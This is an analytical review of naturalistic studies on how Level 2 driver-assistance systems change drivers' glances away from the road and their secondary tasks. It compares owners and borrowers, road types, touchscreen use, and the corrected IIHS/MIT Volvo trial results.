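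Dunn and colleagues then applied one set of glance definitions to these owners and to the borrowers from the federal trial. They counted glances at any part of the windscreen as on the road, and glances at mirrors, side windows, instruments, screens, phones or passengers as off it. They separately counted glances unrelated to driving, which excluded those at mirrors, at instruments and over the shoulder.

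| | Owners, system on | Owners, system off | Borrowers, system on | Borrowers, system off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs with a secondary task | 58% | 47% | 60% | 69% |
| Time with eyes off the road | 20.3% | 13.0% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Time looking at things unrelated to driving | 10.7% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 7.8% |
| Average longest off-road glance | 1.35 s | 0.94 s | 1.22 s | 1.40 s |
| Off-road glances over two seconds | 4.4% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 3.3% |

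(The last two rows cover only epochs with at least one off-road glance. The longest glances are comparable within each group but not between them, since the borrowers' epochs were five seconds longer.)

With the system on, the owners spent 7.3 percentage points more of their time looking away (p = 0.0003). Glances at things unrelated to driving made up 6.3 of those points, so extra checks of the mirrors or the system's status explain very little of the rise. The owners' odds of being busy with something that needed their eyes or hands were 1.8 times as high with the system on (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.74).

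The owners' 0.2% in manual driving amounts to roughly one long glance in 129 epochs, which is too few to support a claim that Level 2 systems made long glances twenty times as common. The 4.4% rests on about 18 glances, still a small number. In the MIT study, 22% of glances down and to the centre screen were long with the system on, compared with 4% with it off. Long glances were much rarer among Dunn and colleagues' owners, even when only glances at things unrelated to driving were counted (6.7% with the system on and 0.5% with it off). Both studies found that long glances were more common with the system on, but they differ a good deal on how common.

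Neither feature alone made a reliable difference to how much these owners looked away from the road. Their eyes were off the road 14.8% of the time with only ACC on, against 13.0% when it was available but off. With only lane keeping on, the figure was 11.8%, against 14.4% when it was available but off. The samples were smaller, especially for lane keeping, but the increase seems to have come when the car handled both speed and steering.

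*Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement* (Noble, Miles and colleagues, 2021) found a change in the same direction among 19 drivers. In a sample of 148, drivers looked away for longer and more often with the assistance on, and they were more likely to be browsing on their phones. By contrast, the borrowers in the federal trial had browsed slightly less with it on. But Noble and colleagues used data from the same Virginia Connected Corridors study, so their result comes from much the same people and should not count as a replication.

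Another early paper on owners supports the federal trial less than it may appear to. In *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems* (2018), Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues filmed 16 Tesla owners for three days. All used Autopilot daily, and 14 were men. Their off-road glances with Autopilot on were described as "somewhat similar" to those of people tuning a radio while driving manually, though the Autopilot glances varied much more. Tuning a radio already involves looking away from the road, so the comparison suggests that Autopilot users look away rather like people busy with a small task. It does not show how the same owners behave when they drive manually and leave the radio alone.

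### Could the difference lie in the measuring?

The definition of off-road affects the results, but not enough to explain the disagreement. Under Russell and colleagues' definition, the borrowers looked away slightly more during secondary tasks with both features on (13.2% of the time, against 11.7% with neither). Under Dunn and colleagues' definition, they looked away slightly less (21.1% against 22.3%). The main difference is that Dunn and colleagues count mirrors and side windows as off-road, while Russell and colleagues count them as on-road. Subtracting Russell's figures from Dunn's suggests that the borrowers spent about 8% of their time during tasks looking at mirrors and side windows with both features on, and about 11% with neither. These estimates are approximate because the two analyses used slightly different sets of epochs.

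That would make the borrowers similar in one respect to MIT's Tesla owners, who also checked their mirrors less with Autopilot on. But unlike the owners, the borrowers did not give that time to phones and screens. When only glances at things unrelated to driving are counted, the borrowers looked away less with the system on, 5.7% of the time against 7.8%, a statistically reliable difference (p = 0.007). Their result differs from the owners' under any definition of looking away.

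Statistical adjustment could also have hidden a real effect, though there is little sign that it hid an increase. If people switch the system on and look at their phones in the same easy driving conditions, adjusting for the road could remove part of the effect. However, the unadjusted figures in the federal trial were already close together. Dunn and colleagues, who allowed for differences between drivers but not for the road or the weather, also found no increase among the borrowers. Adjustment seems to have mattered mainly for secondary tasks, where it may have hidden a fall with the system on. In Dunn and colleagues' analysis, the borrowers' odds of having a task were 1.38 times as high with neither feature on as with both (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.64), whereas Russell and colleagues' adjusted comparison just missed significance.

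Short epochs don't explain the lack of change in the averages either. A 15-second sample makes any single measurement noisy, but it doesn't bias the average share of time, and the owners' epochs were even shorter. With more than a thousand epochs at each level, the trial was fairly precise. On Dunn and colleagues' definition, the borrowers' eyes were off the road for an average of 2.51 seconds per epoch with both features on and 2.70 seconds with neither. Judging from the p-values for the neighbouring comparisons, the margin of error on that difference was roughly 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, or at most about two percentage points, so an increase of seven points, like the owners', would have been obvious.

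Short samples can miss rare, long sequences of glances, such as a driver repeatedly returning to a message for half a minute. Gaspar and Carney (2019) looked for these in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*. Ten people drove a Tesla Model S for a week on their commute along a busy interstate, and the researchers told them to use Autopilot. A research centre run by Toyota funded the work. Overall, drivers spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, they made longer single glances, and the maximum time they spent looking away in one cluster of glances also increased. Gaspar and Carney concluded that partial automation may make drivers more willing to take unusually long looks away.

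The 13% is half of all the time these drivers were not looking ahead. If a study counts glances at the instruments as off-road, those glances could easily hide a modest change in how much people look at their phones.

### Did the borrowers need more time?

Dunn and colleagues suggest that drivers start in a "novelty" phase, when they are still testing the system and may not trust it. Later they come to rely on it, perhaps too much, and start doing other things. If so, the borrowers were still in the novelty phase when they returned the cars, while the owners had left it long before.

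Owners had much more exposure to the features than borrowers did. Borrowers averaged 9.8 hours of driving with both features on, while owners averaged 50 hours during the study, on top of any earlier use. Owners also said at the outset that they knew and trusted their systems. Drivers in a later project reported doing more activities unrelated to driving as they gained experience, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023).

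Distrust is the weakest part of the explanation. After a test drive and before their four weeks with the cars, the borrowers rated their trust in both features at about 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. At the end, the ratings were 5.7 for steering and 5.9 for speed control. They also agreed, at 5.6 on the same scale, that the steering feature worked well enough for them to do something else while using it, but on the whole they did not take on more secondary tasks. Russell and colleagues also found no change over the four weeks in how the system affected secondary tasks, though four weeks may be too short to see one.

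The two groups also differed in manual driving, when there was no automation to trust or distrust. Owners had their eyes off the road 3.5 percentage points more than borrowers did when the system was on, but 5.1 points less when it was off. If only glances unrelated to driving count, the gaps are 5.0 points with the system on and 3.4 with it off. So a theory about how people learn to rely on automation does not explain the part of the disagreement that comes from manual driving, which is between two-fifths and three-fifths of the total, depending on the measure.

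Several ordinary factors might explain the difference between borrowers and owners. Borrowers may look around for the controls in an unfamiliar car whether or not it is steering itself. Their manual epochs also all came from driving above 40 mph with clear lane markings, whereas the owners' could come from any driving above 20 mph. Dunn and colleagues matched the owners' pairs on speed but not on type of road, and owners, like borrowers, used the full system mostly on interstates. If more of the owners' manual epochs came from streets with junctions and shops, where it is harder to look at a phone, then part of the owners' increase reflects the road, though it is hard to tell how much.

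The owners and borrowers also differed in more than experience. The owners chose these cars, and some may have paid for the assistance because they wanted to do other things on the motorway. The borrowers drove the cars the researchers gave them and had a lesson of about an hour and a half, which included instructions to keep their hands on the wheel. *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (2019), a summary from the study's sponsor, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, points out that the owners had no such formal training and that this could account for some of the difference.

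Russell and colleagues add that their borrowers were probably safer drivers than most, because the leased cars counted as state vehicles and anyone driving one had to pass a check of their record. That may be true, but it fits poorly with Dunn and colleagues' figures, in which the borrowers looked away from the road more than the owners did during manual driving.

The results from newcomers to Teslas are the best reason to doubt that drivers need months before they look away more. Gaspar and Carney's drivers had only a week, and they made longer glances with Autopilot on. The people who drove to Bristol and back had the car for an afternoon or a night, and they looked off the road more during secondary tasks, although that difference could be chance. Neither result is strong, because Gaspar and Carney studied only ten commuters and both groups were told to use the system, unlike the borrowers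 in the main trial. Still, if inexperience were enough to prevent the shift, these drivers should not have shown it.

### Were the cars good enough to ignore?

The type of car may have mattered more than the timing of the study, since drivers have good reason to keep watching the road when their car drifts towards the lane markings. Two of the federal trial's ten cars were Teslas, and the others were Audis, Infinitis, Mercedes and Volvos. The steering assistance varied a lot. Some systems steered actively, while others began to steer only as the car approached a lane marking. Drivers who borrowed the cars made 72 comments about the car failing to stay centred in its lane and 83 about it braking hard for slower traffic.

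Russell and colleagues could have tested this by comparing makes, but they reported the results for all the cars together. Their models included the car as a factor, which corrects for drivers of one make looking away more in general but doesn't show whether the system changed behaviour more in one make than in another. An increase among the 24 Tesla borrowers could have been offset by a decrease among some of the others, leaving the average almost unchanged.

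However, the owners' cars were from the same period and often no better. The sampling plan called for eight epochs per driver with both features on, so the twelve Teslas supplied at most about 96 of the 200. To produce the owners' average rise of 7.3 points alone, Tesla drivers would have had to look away about 15 points more with the system on. Anderson and colleagues found a rise of about 8 points among Tesla owners, using a narrower definition of the road and mostly different roads. So the owners of Hondas and Hyundais probably looked away more too, and the quality of the system cannot be the whole explanation.

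The evidence therefore favours a real difference between these two groups over a fault in how Virginia Tech measured the borrowers. Ownership is the best-supported explanation for why the trial found so little change. But "ownership" here includes months of practice, the decision to buy the car, the lack of a lesson, and the kind of manual driving used as the comparison. Two datasets cannot separate these factors, and the result does not measure how any one driver changes over time.

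Neither dataset can show why drivers switched the system on at a given moment. Owners, unlike borrowers, may have learned to turn it on when they wanted to read something. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) announced an analysis with Virginia Tech to examine whether drivers do this. It would use data from more than 230 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems, each recorded for up to 18 months.

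## How does the shift depend on the road, the speed and the task?

Drivers use Level 2 systems mostly on motorways. For *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions*, Stapel, Happee and colleagues (2022) lent cars to Dutch drivers, who drove manually for a month and then used the assistance as they liked for two more months. Three Tesla drivers had both steering and speed control on for 63% of their highway time, and seven BMW drivers for 57%. On roads with limits below 70 km/h (about 43 mph), the drivers used the assistance less than 8% of the time.

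Little Level 2 driving therefore happens on streets. Streets are still worth studying because they have crossing traffic, the hazard that Autopilot missed in the Williston crash.

### Twelve owners on ordinary streets

Anderson and colleagues studied 12 Tesla owners from the Virginia Connected Corridors study, eight men and four women aged 32 to 68. They analysed 771 epochs of driving on roads with driveways, car-park exits and junctions. Automated steering and speed control were both on in 439 epochs, and both available but off in the other 332. One of the three authors worked for General Motors, which sells a rival system.

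| Average per 30-second epoch | Forward view only, system on | Forward view only, system off | Mirrors and instruments also on-road, system on | Mirrors and instruments also on-road, system off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes-off-road time | 6.88 s | 4.58 s | 3.94 s | 2.05 s |
| Longest off-road glance | 1.79 s | 1.12 s | 1.39 s | 0.73 s |
| Mean off-road glance | 0.90 s | 0.70 s | 0.88 s | 0.56 s |
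| Number of off-road glances | 7.00 | 5.94 | 3.35 | 2.35 |

All eight differences were statistically reliable. If only the forward view counts as the road, drivers looked away 18% more often with the system on, and the average look was 29% longer. Together, these increases account for roughly the 50% rise in total time spent looking away, and longer looks contributed more than extra ones.

The mean glance duration is harder to interpret when mirrors and instruments count as on-road. Some epochs then probably contained no off-road glances, and Anderson and colleagues seem to have entered these as zero seconds, which lowers the mean. Dividing the total off-road time by the number of off-road glances avoids this problem and gives 1.18 seconds per glance with the system on and 0.87 with it off, so individual glances did get longer.

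Some of the longest looks happened when the car had almost stopped. When the researchers left out epochs in which the speed fell below 0.5 mph, the longest glance (forward view only) averaged 1.56 seconds with the system on and 1.11 with it off, which narrowed the gap from 0.67 to 0.45 seconds. A long look at a screen is less worrying in a stationary queue than at 40 mph, so the smaller gap is the better guide to risk.

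### Straight across a junction, and in a turn

Coders also noted what the car did in the last six seconds of each epoch. In 506 epochs it was on a straight stretch with no junction, in 159 it drove straight through a junction, and in 106 it turned. The difference between driving with the system on and off varied a good deal among these three situations.

| Last six seconds of the epoch | Extra eyes-off-road time with the system on (forward view only) | Extra off-road glances (forward view only) | Extra off-road glances (mirrors and instruments also on-road) |
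|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, no junction | 2.89 s | 1.34 | 0.72* |
| Straight through a junction | 3.72 s | 2.90 | 2.48 |
| Turning | 0.31 s* | −1.07* | −0.23* |

(* Not statistically reliable.)

In manual driving, the owners looked away less often when driving through a junction than on an open stretch. With the system on, they kept looking away until they had to turn. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the size of one effect depends on another condition.

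A likely reason is that a turn gives an Autopilot driver something new to do, while driving straight through a junction does not. The drivers' hand positions support this. With the system on, drivers had their hands off the wheel in 83% of epochs on straight stretches, 60% when driving straight through junctions and only 16% in turns. With it off, the figures were 46%, 38% and 34%. The coders counted a driver as hands-off if only the fingers or a wrist touched the wheel. Most of these drivers were therefore probably steering for themselves in the turns.

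More drivers held the wheel when crossing a junction than on open road, so they had apparently noticed the junction and prepared a little, even though they didn't look away any less.

Careful checks for crossing traffic can't explain most of the result. Drivers sensibly look at the side windows at a junction, and those glances count as off-road when only the forward view is on-road. But even when glances through the side windows and at the mirrors and instruments counted as on-road, drivers going straight through a junction made 2.48 more off-road glances with the system on. Those glances went to the centre screen, a phone, a passenger or something else in the cabin. A few may have been checks of the speed or the system's status on the centre screen.

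The evidence is weaker for time than for the number of glances. When mirrors and instruments counted as on-road, the interaction for total eyes-off-road time just missed statistical significance. The increase in mean glance duration did not depend on the type of junction under either definition of on-road. For the longest glance, Anderson and colleagues found an interaction only when the forward view alone counted as on-road and near-stationary epochs were excluded.

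The 0.31-second gap in turns is also uncertain. There were so few turning epochs that the margin of error is nearly two seconds either way. The gap is probably smaller in turns than elsewhere, but it may not be zero.

The three gaps in time average 2.31 seconds, which matches the overall difference of 2.30. The overall figure therefore gives turns as much weight as straight road, although only 14% of the epochs ended in a turn. Weighting the gaps by number of epochs gives about 2.7 seconds. This weighted figure still does not describe an average minute on these streets, because the researchers chose the epochs to cover particular manoeuvres.

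### Fast roads and slow ones

The same 12 owners also supplied 146 epochs from controlled-access roads, such as motorways, where traffic joins only at ramps. These epochs lasted ten seconds, so Anderson and colleagues compared them with the last ten seconds of each street epoch. When only the forward view counted as the road, drivers looked away for 2.42 of the ten seconds on controlled-access roads and 1.96 on streets.

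On one measure, the system also increased looking away more on the faster roads. When glances at mirrors and instruments counted as looking at the road, the system added 0.95 seconds of looking away per ten seconds on those roads and 0.30 seconds on streets, where the increase was not statistically reliable. The researchers found this pattern in only one of the eight measures they tested, so it could be chance. In about a third of the street epochs, the car reached a junction in the last ten seconds, which made the streets look more demanding than they usually are.

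On the streets, drivers looked away for longer at lower speeds. Their longest glance was about a third of a second longer when the average speed was under 37 mph than when it was above, and their mean glance was 0.11 seconds longer. General Motors had chosen the 37 mph threshold for proprietary reasons. The effect was much the same with the system on and off. Drivers may look away on motorways because the road is simple, despite the speed, and on slow streets because they seem to have time to react, even though the street is complicated.

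### More tasks, or longer looks?

The coders found 185 secondary tasks in the 439 epochs with the system on (about 42 per hundred) and 132 in the 332 epochs with it off (about 40 per hundred). The odds ratio was 1.15 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.55), so the difference in how often drivers did secondary tasks was not statistically reliable. Yet drivers spent nearly twice as much time looking at things other than the road, mirrors and instruments when the system was on.

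An increase in the number of tasks could not explain all of that rise, because even at the top of the confidence interval the increase would be only about a quarter. The rest must come from drivers looking away more during each task, choosing tasks that need more looking, or looking around the cabin without doing anything the coders counted. We can't tell these apart from the total because, as in the federal trial, it includes talking and phone browsing alike.

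Mercedes-Benz's test cars logged every touch of the centre screen together with the driver's gaze, which makes it possible to hold the activity roughly constant and see whether the glances still change.

### Touching the screen in a Mercedes

Ebel and colleagues collected data over the air from more than 100 cars in Mercedes-Benz's internal fleet between October 2021 and January 2022. Employees used the cars for tests, transfers and leisure. A stereo camera behind the steering wheel tracked the driver's pupils, and software assigned each glance to an area of the cabin. It detected glances at the centre screen correctly more than 90% of the time. No one could check the software's results against video, because the cars' production systems could not save any.

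A sequence began when the driver touched the screen and ended when ten seconds had passed without another touch. From 30,158 sequences, the researchers removed any in which the car stood still, a passenger had a seat belt fastened, the assistance level changed or the eye tracker lost the driver's eyes for more than 0.3 seconds. This left 10,139 sequences, 8,655 of them in manual driving, 770 with only ACC and 714 with ACC and lane centring. Excluding sequences with a belted passenger makes it fairly certain that the driver touched the screen, but it also means that the results apply to people driving alone.

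The average glance at the screen was 12% longer with ACC than in manual driving, and 20% longer with both functions on. In the fitted model, a typical glance lasts about 1.25 seconds in manual driving and 1.51 seconds with both on, a difference of 0.26 seconds. Ebel and colleagues also report a difference of 0.45 seconds, which is probably an ordinary average raised by a minority of very long glances. Those glances affect the model less because it uses the logarithm of glance length.

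For glances of more than two seconds, the researchers modelled the odds that a sequence contained at least one:

log(odds) = −0.94 + *b* + *u*

where *b* is 0 in manual driving, 1.00 with ACC and 1.29 with both functions on, and *u* allows for differences between trips. For a typical trip (*u* = 0), the chance of a long glance is 28% in manual driving, 51% with ACC and 59% with both. These correspond to the published odds ratios of 2.7 and 3.6. An odds ratio of 3.6 sounds like nearly four times as many long glances, but the chance itself only doubles.

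Ebel and colleagues compare their reported 263% increase with the 425% increase in MIT's Autopilot data, but the two percentages measure different things. MIT's is the rise in the share of glances that were long, while the Mercedes figure is the rise in the odds that a sequence of glances contained at least one long glance. A sequence with more glances has more chances to include a long one. Both studies found an increase, but the gap between 263% and 425% does not mean that Tesla drivers changed more.

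### Maps and lists, but not plain buttons

The logs also recorded which part of the screen the driver touched. With ACC and lane centring on, the odds that a sequence included the map were 2.3 times as high as in manual driving, and the odds for lists, such as suggested destinations, were 1.6 times as high. Drivers also used tabs and app icons more. Their use of plain buttons and of the fixed bar with the home button, music and climate controls showed no reliable change.

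According to the model, drivers on a straight road at low speed used the map in about 5% of manual sequences and 12% of those with both functions on. Drivers have to read or search maps and lists, whereas they can find a fixed button from habit. Ebel and colleagues suggest that drivers save visually harder tasks for when driving is easier. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that people use maps as well as Level 2 systems on long or unfamiliar journeys.

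These odds also cover only sequences that had already begun, so they cannot show whether drivers started using the screen more often per hour with the assistance on. Ebel and colleagues say that drivers interacted with the screen more, but to measure the hourly rate they would have needed to compare the number of sequences with the time driven at each level of assistance.

Some of the longer glances could be due to which screen element drivers used, since reading a map takes longer than pressing a button. The model of glance length included the assistance, the speed and the curvature of the road, but not the element touched. In the Mercedes data, therefore, all the drivers were using the touchscreen, but not necessarily for the same task.

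*Multitasking while Driving* (2023) extended this work to 31,378 sequences over a full year. With both functions on, the average glance at the screen was 36% longer than in manual driving, and drivers made 17% more touches per sequence. The odds of a long glance were again 3.6 times as high, while the odds ratio for the map fell to 1.62. Both analyses found longer glances and more map use, but their figures are not directly comparable, and the exact size of either effect is less certain.

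### What happens in a bend

Drivers in the Mercedes data took shorter glances at the screen when they drove faster or the road curved. In manual driving, the average glance was about 7% shorter at 50 to 100 km/h than below 50 km/h, and 10% shorter above 100 km/h (62 mph). At low speed, a curve shortened the average glance by 5%. Drivers were also less likely to use the map on curves, with odds 0.68 times those on a straight road. The assistance affected glances more than either speed or curvature did.

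On straight roads, drivers with both functions on looked at the screen for longer than in manual driving in all three speed ranges. The increase was 17% at under 50 km/h, 26% at 50 to 100 km/h and 17% above 100 km/h.

Bends are where the level of assistance matters most, because ACC leaves the steering to the driver and lane centring does not. The coefficients that Ebel and colleagues fitted imply these chances of at least one long glance in a touchscreen sequence:

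| Speed and road | Manual | ACC only | ACC and lane centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 km/h, straight | 37% | 48% | 61% |
| Under 50 km/h, curved | 27% | 48% | 37% |
| 50–100 km/h, straight | 29% | 58% | 66% |
| 50–100 km/h, curved | 17% | 27% | 43% |
| Over 100 km/h, straight | 25% | 55% | 52% |
| Over 100 km/h, curved | 9% | 26% | 65% |

Above 100 km/h, drivers who were steering for themselves took far fewer long looks in bends than on straights, but drivers using lane centring did not. The average glance in fast bends was 47% longer with lane centring than with ACC alone. At lower speeds, drivers using lane centring took fewer long looks in bends than on straights, perhaps because people are less willing to trust the steering in a sharp bend in town than in a gentle one on a motorway.

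Some combinations of speed, curve and assistance had only 30 to 50 sequences, so the 65% in particular may be quite inaccurate. I would not conclude anything from it being higher than the 52% on straight roads. The difference between 9% in manual driving and 65% with lane centring is more convincing, and it was statistically significant.

The owners in Virginia behaved similarly at junctions. In both studies, manual drivers looked away less when the road became more demanding, while drivers with the system on did so mainly when they had to steer. This may mean that drivers base how much they can look away more on how much work the car leaves them than on what might go wrong, though neither study tested this directly.

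### Looking back and forth

A driver typing an address alternates between looking at the screen and the road, which researchers call visual time-sharing. The total time spent looking away matters, but so does the length of each look back at the road, because a brief one may not be enough to notice that the car ahead is slowing.

Alberto Morando, who later led the MIT analyses of Autopilot, studied the shift at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, using data from ten Volvo V60s. Volvo employees drove the cars in 2014 and 2015, and an eye tracker classified their gaze as on-path or off-path 60 times a second. The cars had adaptive cruise control and a lane keeping aid, which may have done less of the steering than Autopilot or the Mercedes system.

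*A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation* (Morando, Victor and Dozza, 2019) found that glances in routine driving depended on whether the assistance was on, whether there was a car ahead and whether it was light or dark. Morando's thesis, *Drivers’ response to attentional demand in automated driving* (2019), reports that drivers looked at the path less with the assistance on, less on an open road than behind another car, and less by day than at night. They adjusted to traffic and darkness whether or not the assistance was on. This is more reassuring than the result from the Virginia junctions, where a car ahead made no difference to the glances.

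For the second model, Morando, Victor and Dozza (2020), in *A Bayesian reference model for visual time-sharing behaviour*, automatically identified time-sharing as a sequence of at least three off-path glances, with no look at the path between them lasting more than three seconds. They chose three seconds because 95% of the looks at the road in an earlier study of phone use were shorter than that.

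Suppose a driver looks away for 0.9 seconds, at the road for 1.4, away for 1.2, at the road for 0.8 and away for 0.7, and then watches the road for five seconds. The rule counts this as one sequence lasting 5.0 seconds, with the driver looking at the road for 44% of it. Because the rule doesn't use information about what the driver was doing, it can run on thousands of hours of data, but it can also misclassify a series of mirror checks as distraction.

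The rule found 1,770 sequences, 296 in manual driving and 1,474 with the assistance on, all in daylight on straight, open roads at more than 60 km/h. The assistance made hardly any difference to them:

- The mean off-path glance lasted 0.94 seconds in manual driving and 0.98 with the assistance on. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.07 to 0.15 seconds.
- Drivers had their eyes on the path for 49% of the time in manual sequences and 48% in assisted ones.
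- The median sequence lasted 7.4 seconds in manual driving and 7.6 with the assistance on.

In routine driving on the same kind of road, though, drivers looked at the path for a median of about 85% of the time in manual driving and 79% with the assistance on. They may therefore have time-shared more often with the assistance on, but in much the same way. This is a guess, because Morando and colleagues did not report how often drivers time-shared per hour. If drivers looked at the path 90% of the time when not time-sharing (an invented figure), time-sharing would have to rise from about 12% to 26% of driving time to produce the drop.

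The comparison has two weaknesses. Only two of the 16 drivers contributed sequences of both kinds, so it is mostly between different people. The definition of time-sharing also excludes some of the behaviour that changed most in the Tesla and Mercedes studies. For example, it does not count a single four-second look at the screen with long looks at the road before and after.

### Where eye trackers and human coders agree

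Drivers spent less time looking ahead with the assistance on, and both methods measured a similar drop. When only the forward view counts as the road, the Tesla owners in Anderson and colleagues' hand-coded data looked at it 85% of the time in manual driving and 77% with Autopilot on. The Volvo tracker gave 85% and 79%. The match is partly luck, since the cars, roads and countries differed, and the Volvo figures are medians while the Tesla ones are means. Still, a fault in one method would be unlikely to produce the same drop in the other.

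MIT's coders found that glances down and to the centre screen lasted 0.3 seconds longer with Autopilot on, and the Mercedes model implies a similar increase of 0.26 seconds for glances at the touchscreen. MIT's category included phones, but the Mercedes trackers could not detect them, so the similar results suggest that phone use does not fully explain the longer glances.

The Volvo data are the exception, because off-path glances changed little in length during either routine driving or time-sharing. The tracker did not distinguish glances at mirrors from glances at screens, which would have diluted any change in screen glances alone. The result could also be due to the weaker steering assistance or to the drivers being employees of the carmaker.

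Morando estimates that coding one minute of video by hand takes about 50 minutes. Automatic tracking can save much of that time, but it depends on seeing the eyes. Stapel and colleagues had to rely on head position, and their software correctly classified where drivers were attending only 69% of the time. They judged that too poor for studying attention and recommended tracking gaze directly.

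## Do drivers look away more as they get used to the system?

People who borrow a car with a Level 2 system tend to do more things besides driving while at the wheel as the weeks pass. It is less clear whether the system causes this, or whether they look away from the road more, because most researchers who followed drivers over time coded tasks and hands instead of glances. Such changes are called behavioural adaptation, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development defined in 1990 as behaviour that may follow a change to roads or vehicles and that the people who made the change did not intend (quoted in Kim, 2026).

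### The Volvo trial and its correction

The best-known evidence comes from MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. In November 2020 they announced results for 20 volunteers in Massachusetts who each borrowed a car for four weeks. Ten drove a Range Rover Evoque with ACC, and ten drove a Volvo S90 with ACC and Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. The researchers looked for drivers using a phone, operating the car's controls or taking both hands off the wheel. They called all of this "disengagement", which here does not mean switching the system off.

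IIHS then found errors in the Volvo data, caused by the way coders had handled the video. According to a notice now at the top of IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), the team recoded all the Volvo footage and recalculated the results. The team also dropped the Range Rover drivers, whose data had no apparent errors but had not been validated in the same way. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) therefore covers only ten drivers.

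The correction made both headline figures larger:

| With Pilot Assist, after a month | Announced in 2020 | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of inattention | more than 2 times as likely as at the start | more than 3 times as likely as at the start |
| Both hands off the wheel | more than 12 times as likely as in manual driving | 17 times as likely as at the start |

Unlike the two figures for inattention, the two for hands are printed with different baselines. A later analysis of the same ten drivers suggests that the correction notice has the right number but the wrong baseline. In that analysis, the odds of driving with both hands off the wheel in the last two weeks were 17.4 times those in manual driving and 9.55 times those with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks. The fair comparison is probably 12 times before the correction and 17 times after it, both against manual driving.

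Both numbers are based on very little driving. In that later analysis, the ten drivers' footage from the last two weeks includes about one hour with Pilot Assist on. They had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that time, or less than four minutes. The 95% confidence interval for the 17.4 figure is 3.44 to 87.9.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Continued Use of Automated Driver Assistance Systems* (2020), the uncorrected version, is still in circulation and describes twenty volunteers and two models of car. The drivers whom the team withdrew seem to be the subject of *Behavior Change over Time When Driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2022), which covers ten people using ACC for four weeks. From the first two weeks to the second two, their odds of using electronics or letting go of the wheel rose more with ACC on than in manual driving. The Volvo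 drivers showed no such pattern with ACC alone, so the results for the two cars differ on whether drivers change their habits when they still have to steer.

### Three groups and two software updates

IIHS and MIT later analysed 29 Volvo drivers in *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), and the journal version appeared in September 2025 as *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. During the trial, Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice at routine services, without the researchers asking them to. After the June 2017 update, the steering assistance stayed on in places where it used to drop out, such as tunnels and sharp curves. The July 2018 update made the reminders to hold the wheel more urgent. Group A (ten people, including those in the corrected paper) drove before both updates, group B (ten) between them, and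 group C (nine) after both.

Analysts watched video from an overhead camera and recorded, second by second, whether the driver was doing a "visual-manual" task, one that takes the hands and usually the eyes. These tasks were using a phone or the car's controls, eating, drinking, grooming, reaching for things and reading. The analysts also recorded whether both hands were off the wheel. They did not record glances, so the results show how busy drivers were, not how long they looked away. All the footage came from limited-access roads at more than 25 mph.

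| Share of time on visual-manual tasks | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Odds ratio, Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 against weeks 1–2 (95% interval) | 3.28 (0.96 to 11.2) | 4.37 (1.20 to 15.8) | 0.91 (0.69 to 1.21) |

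Drivers in groups A and B at first did visual-manual tasks less often with Pilot Assist on than in manual driving, and later did them more often. Only group B's rise was statistically reliable, since group A's interval just includes 1. In group C, the odds of a visual-manual task in the first two weeks were already 2.25 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving (95% interval 1.10 to 4.58), and the level with Pilot Assist then stayed much the same. The odds ratio for group C's change over time with Pilot Assist is slightly below 1 although the raw share rose slightly, probably because the statistical model allows for some drivers having supplied far more footage than others.

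Drivers may also relax in a borrowed car whether or not it is steering. To adjust for this, one can divide the change with Pilot Assist by the change in manual driving. In group A, the odds in manual driving rose by a factor of 1.39, so the part specific to Pilot Assist is 3.28 / 1.39, or about 2.4. The same calculation gives 4.37 / 0.87, or about 5.0, for group B and 0.91 / 1.53, or about 0.6, for group C. In group C, the gap between assisted and manual driving narrowed because these drivers took on more tasks in manual driving. The uncertainty around all three results is large.

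Where drivers look can depend on the kind of task they are doing. In group B, the whole rise came from eating, grooming and similar activities, which went from 1.1% to 24.0% of the time with Pilot Assist, while use of electronics fell. That 24.0% is a share of only 0.6 hours, or less than nine minutes among ten people, so a few long meals could account for most of it. In group C, much of the time on electronics was spent holding a phone, which a driver can do while looking straight ahead.

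Of the activities listed, manipulating a phone, such as by typing, most reliably takes drivers' eyes off the road. With Pilot Assist on, it rose from 1.3% to 6.3% of the time in group A and stayed below 1% in the other two groups. The 6.3% corresponds to about seven half-minute episodes. The odds ratio for the increase is 6.57, with an interval from 0.04 to 1,065, so the result is compatible with almost any change in either direction.

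### Why was group C busy from the start?

Ian Reagan, who led the study, is quoted in The Washington Times (2024) as saying of the differences among the groups that "we couldn’t say for sure they were related to the software changes". The software is a plausible explanation, since a system that drops out less often is easier to ignore, but group B also had the improved steering, and its drivers began cautiously.

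Training and recruitment changed along with the software. The researchers trained groups A and B with material that stressed the system's limits. With group C, they stressed its benefits and demonstrated it before each volunteer tried it. For group C, they also asked for volunteers who drove at least 100 highway miles a week.

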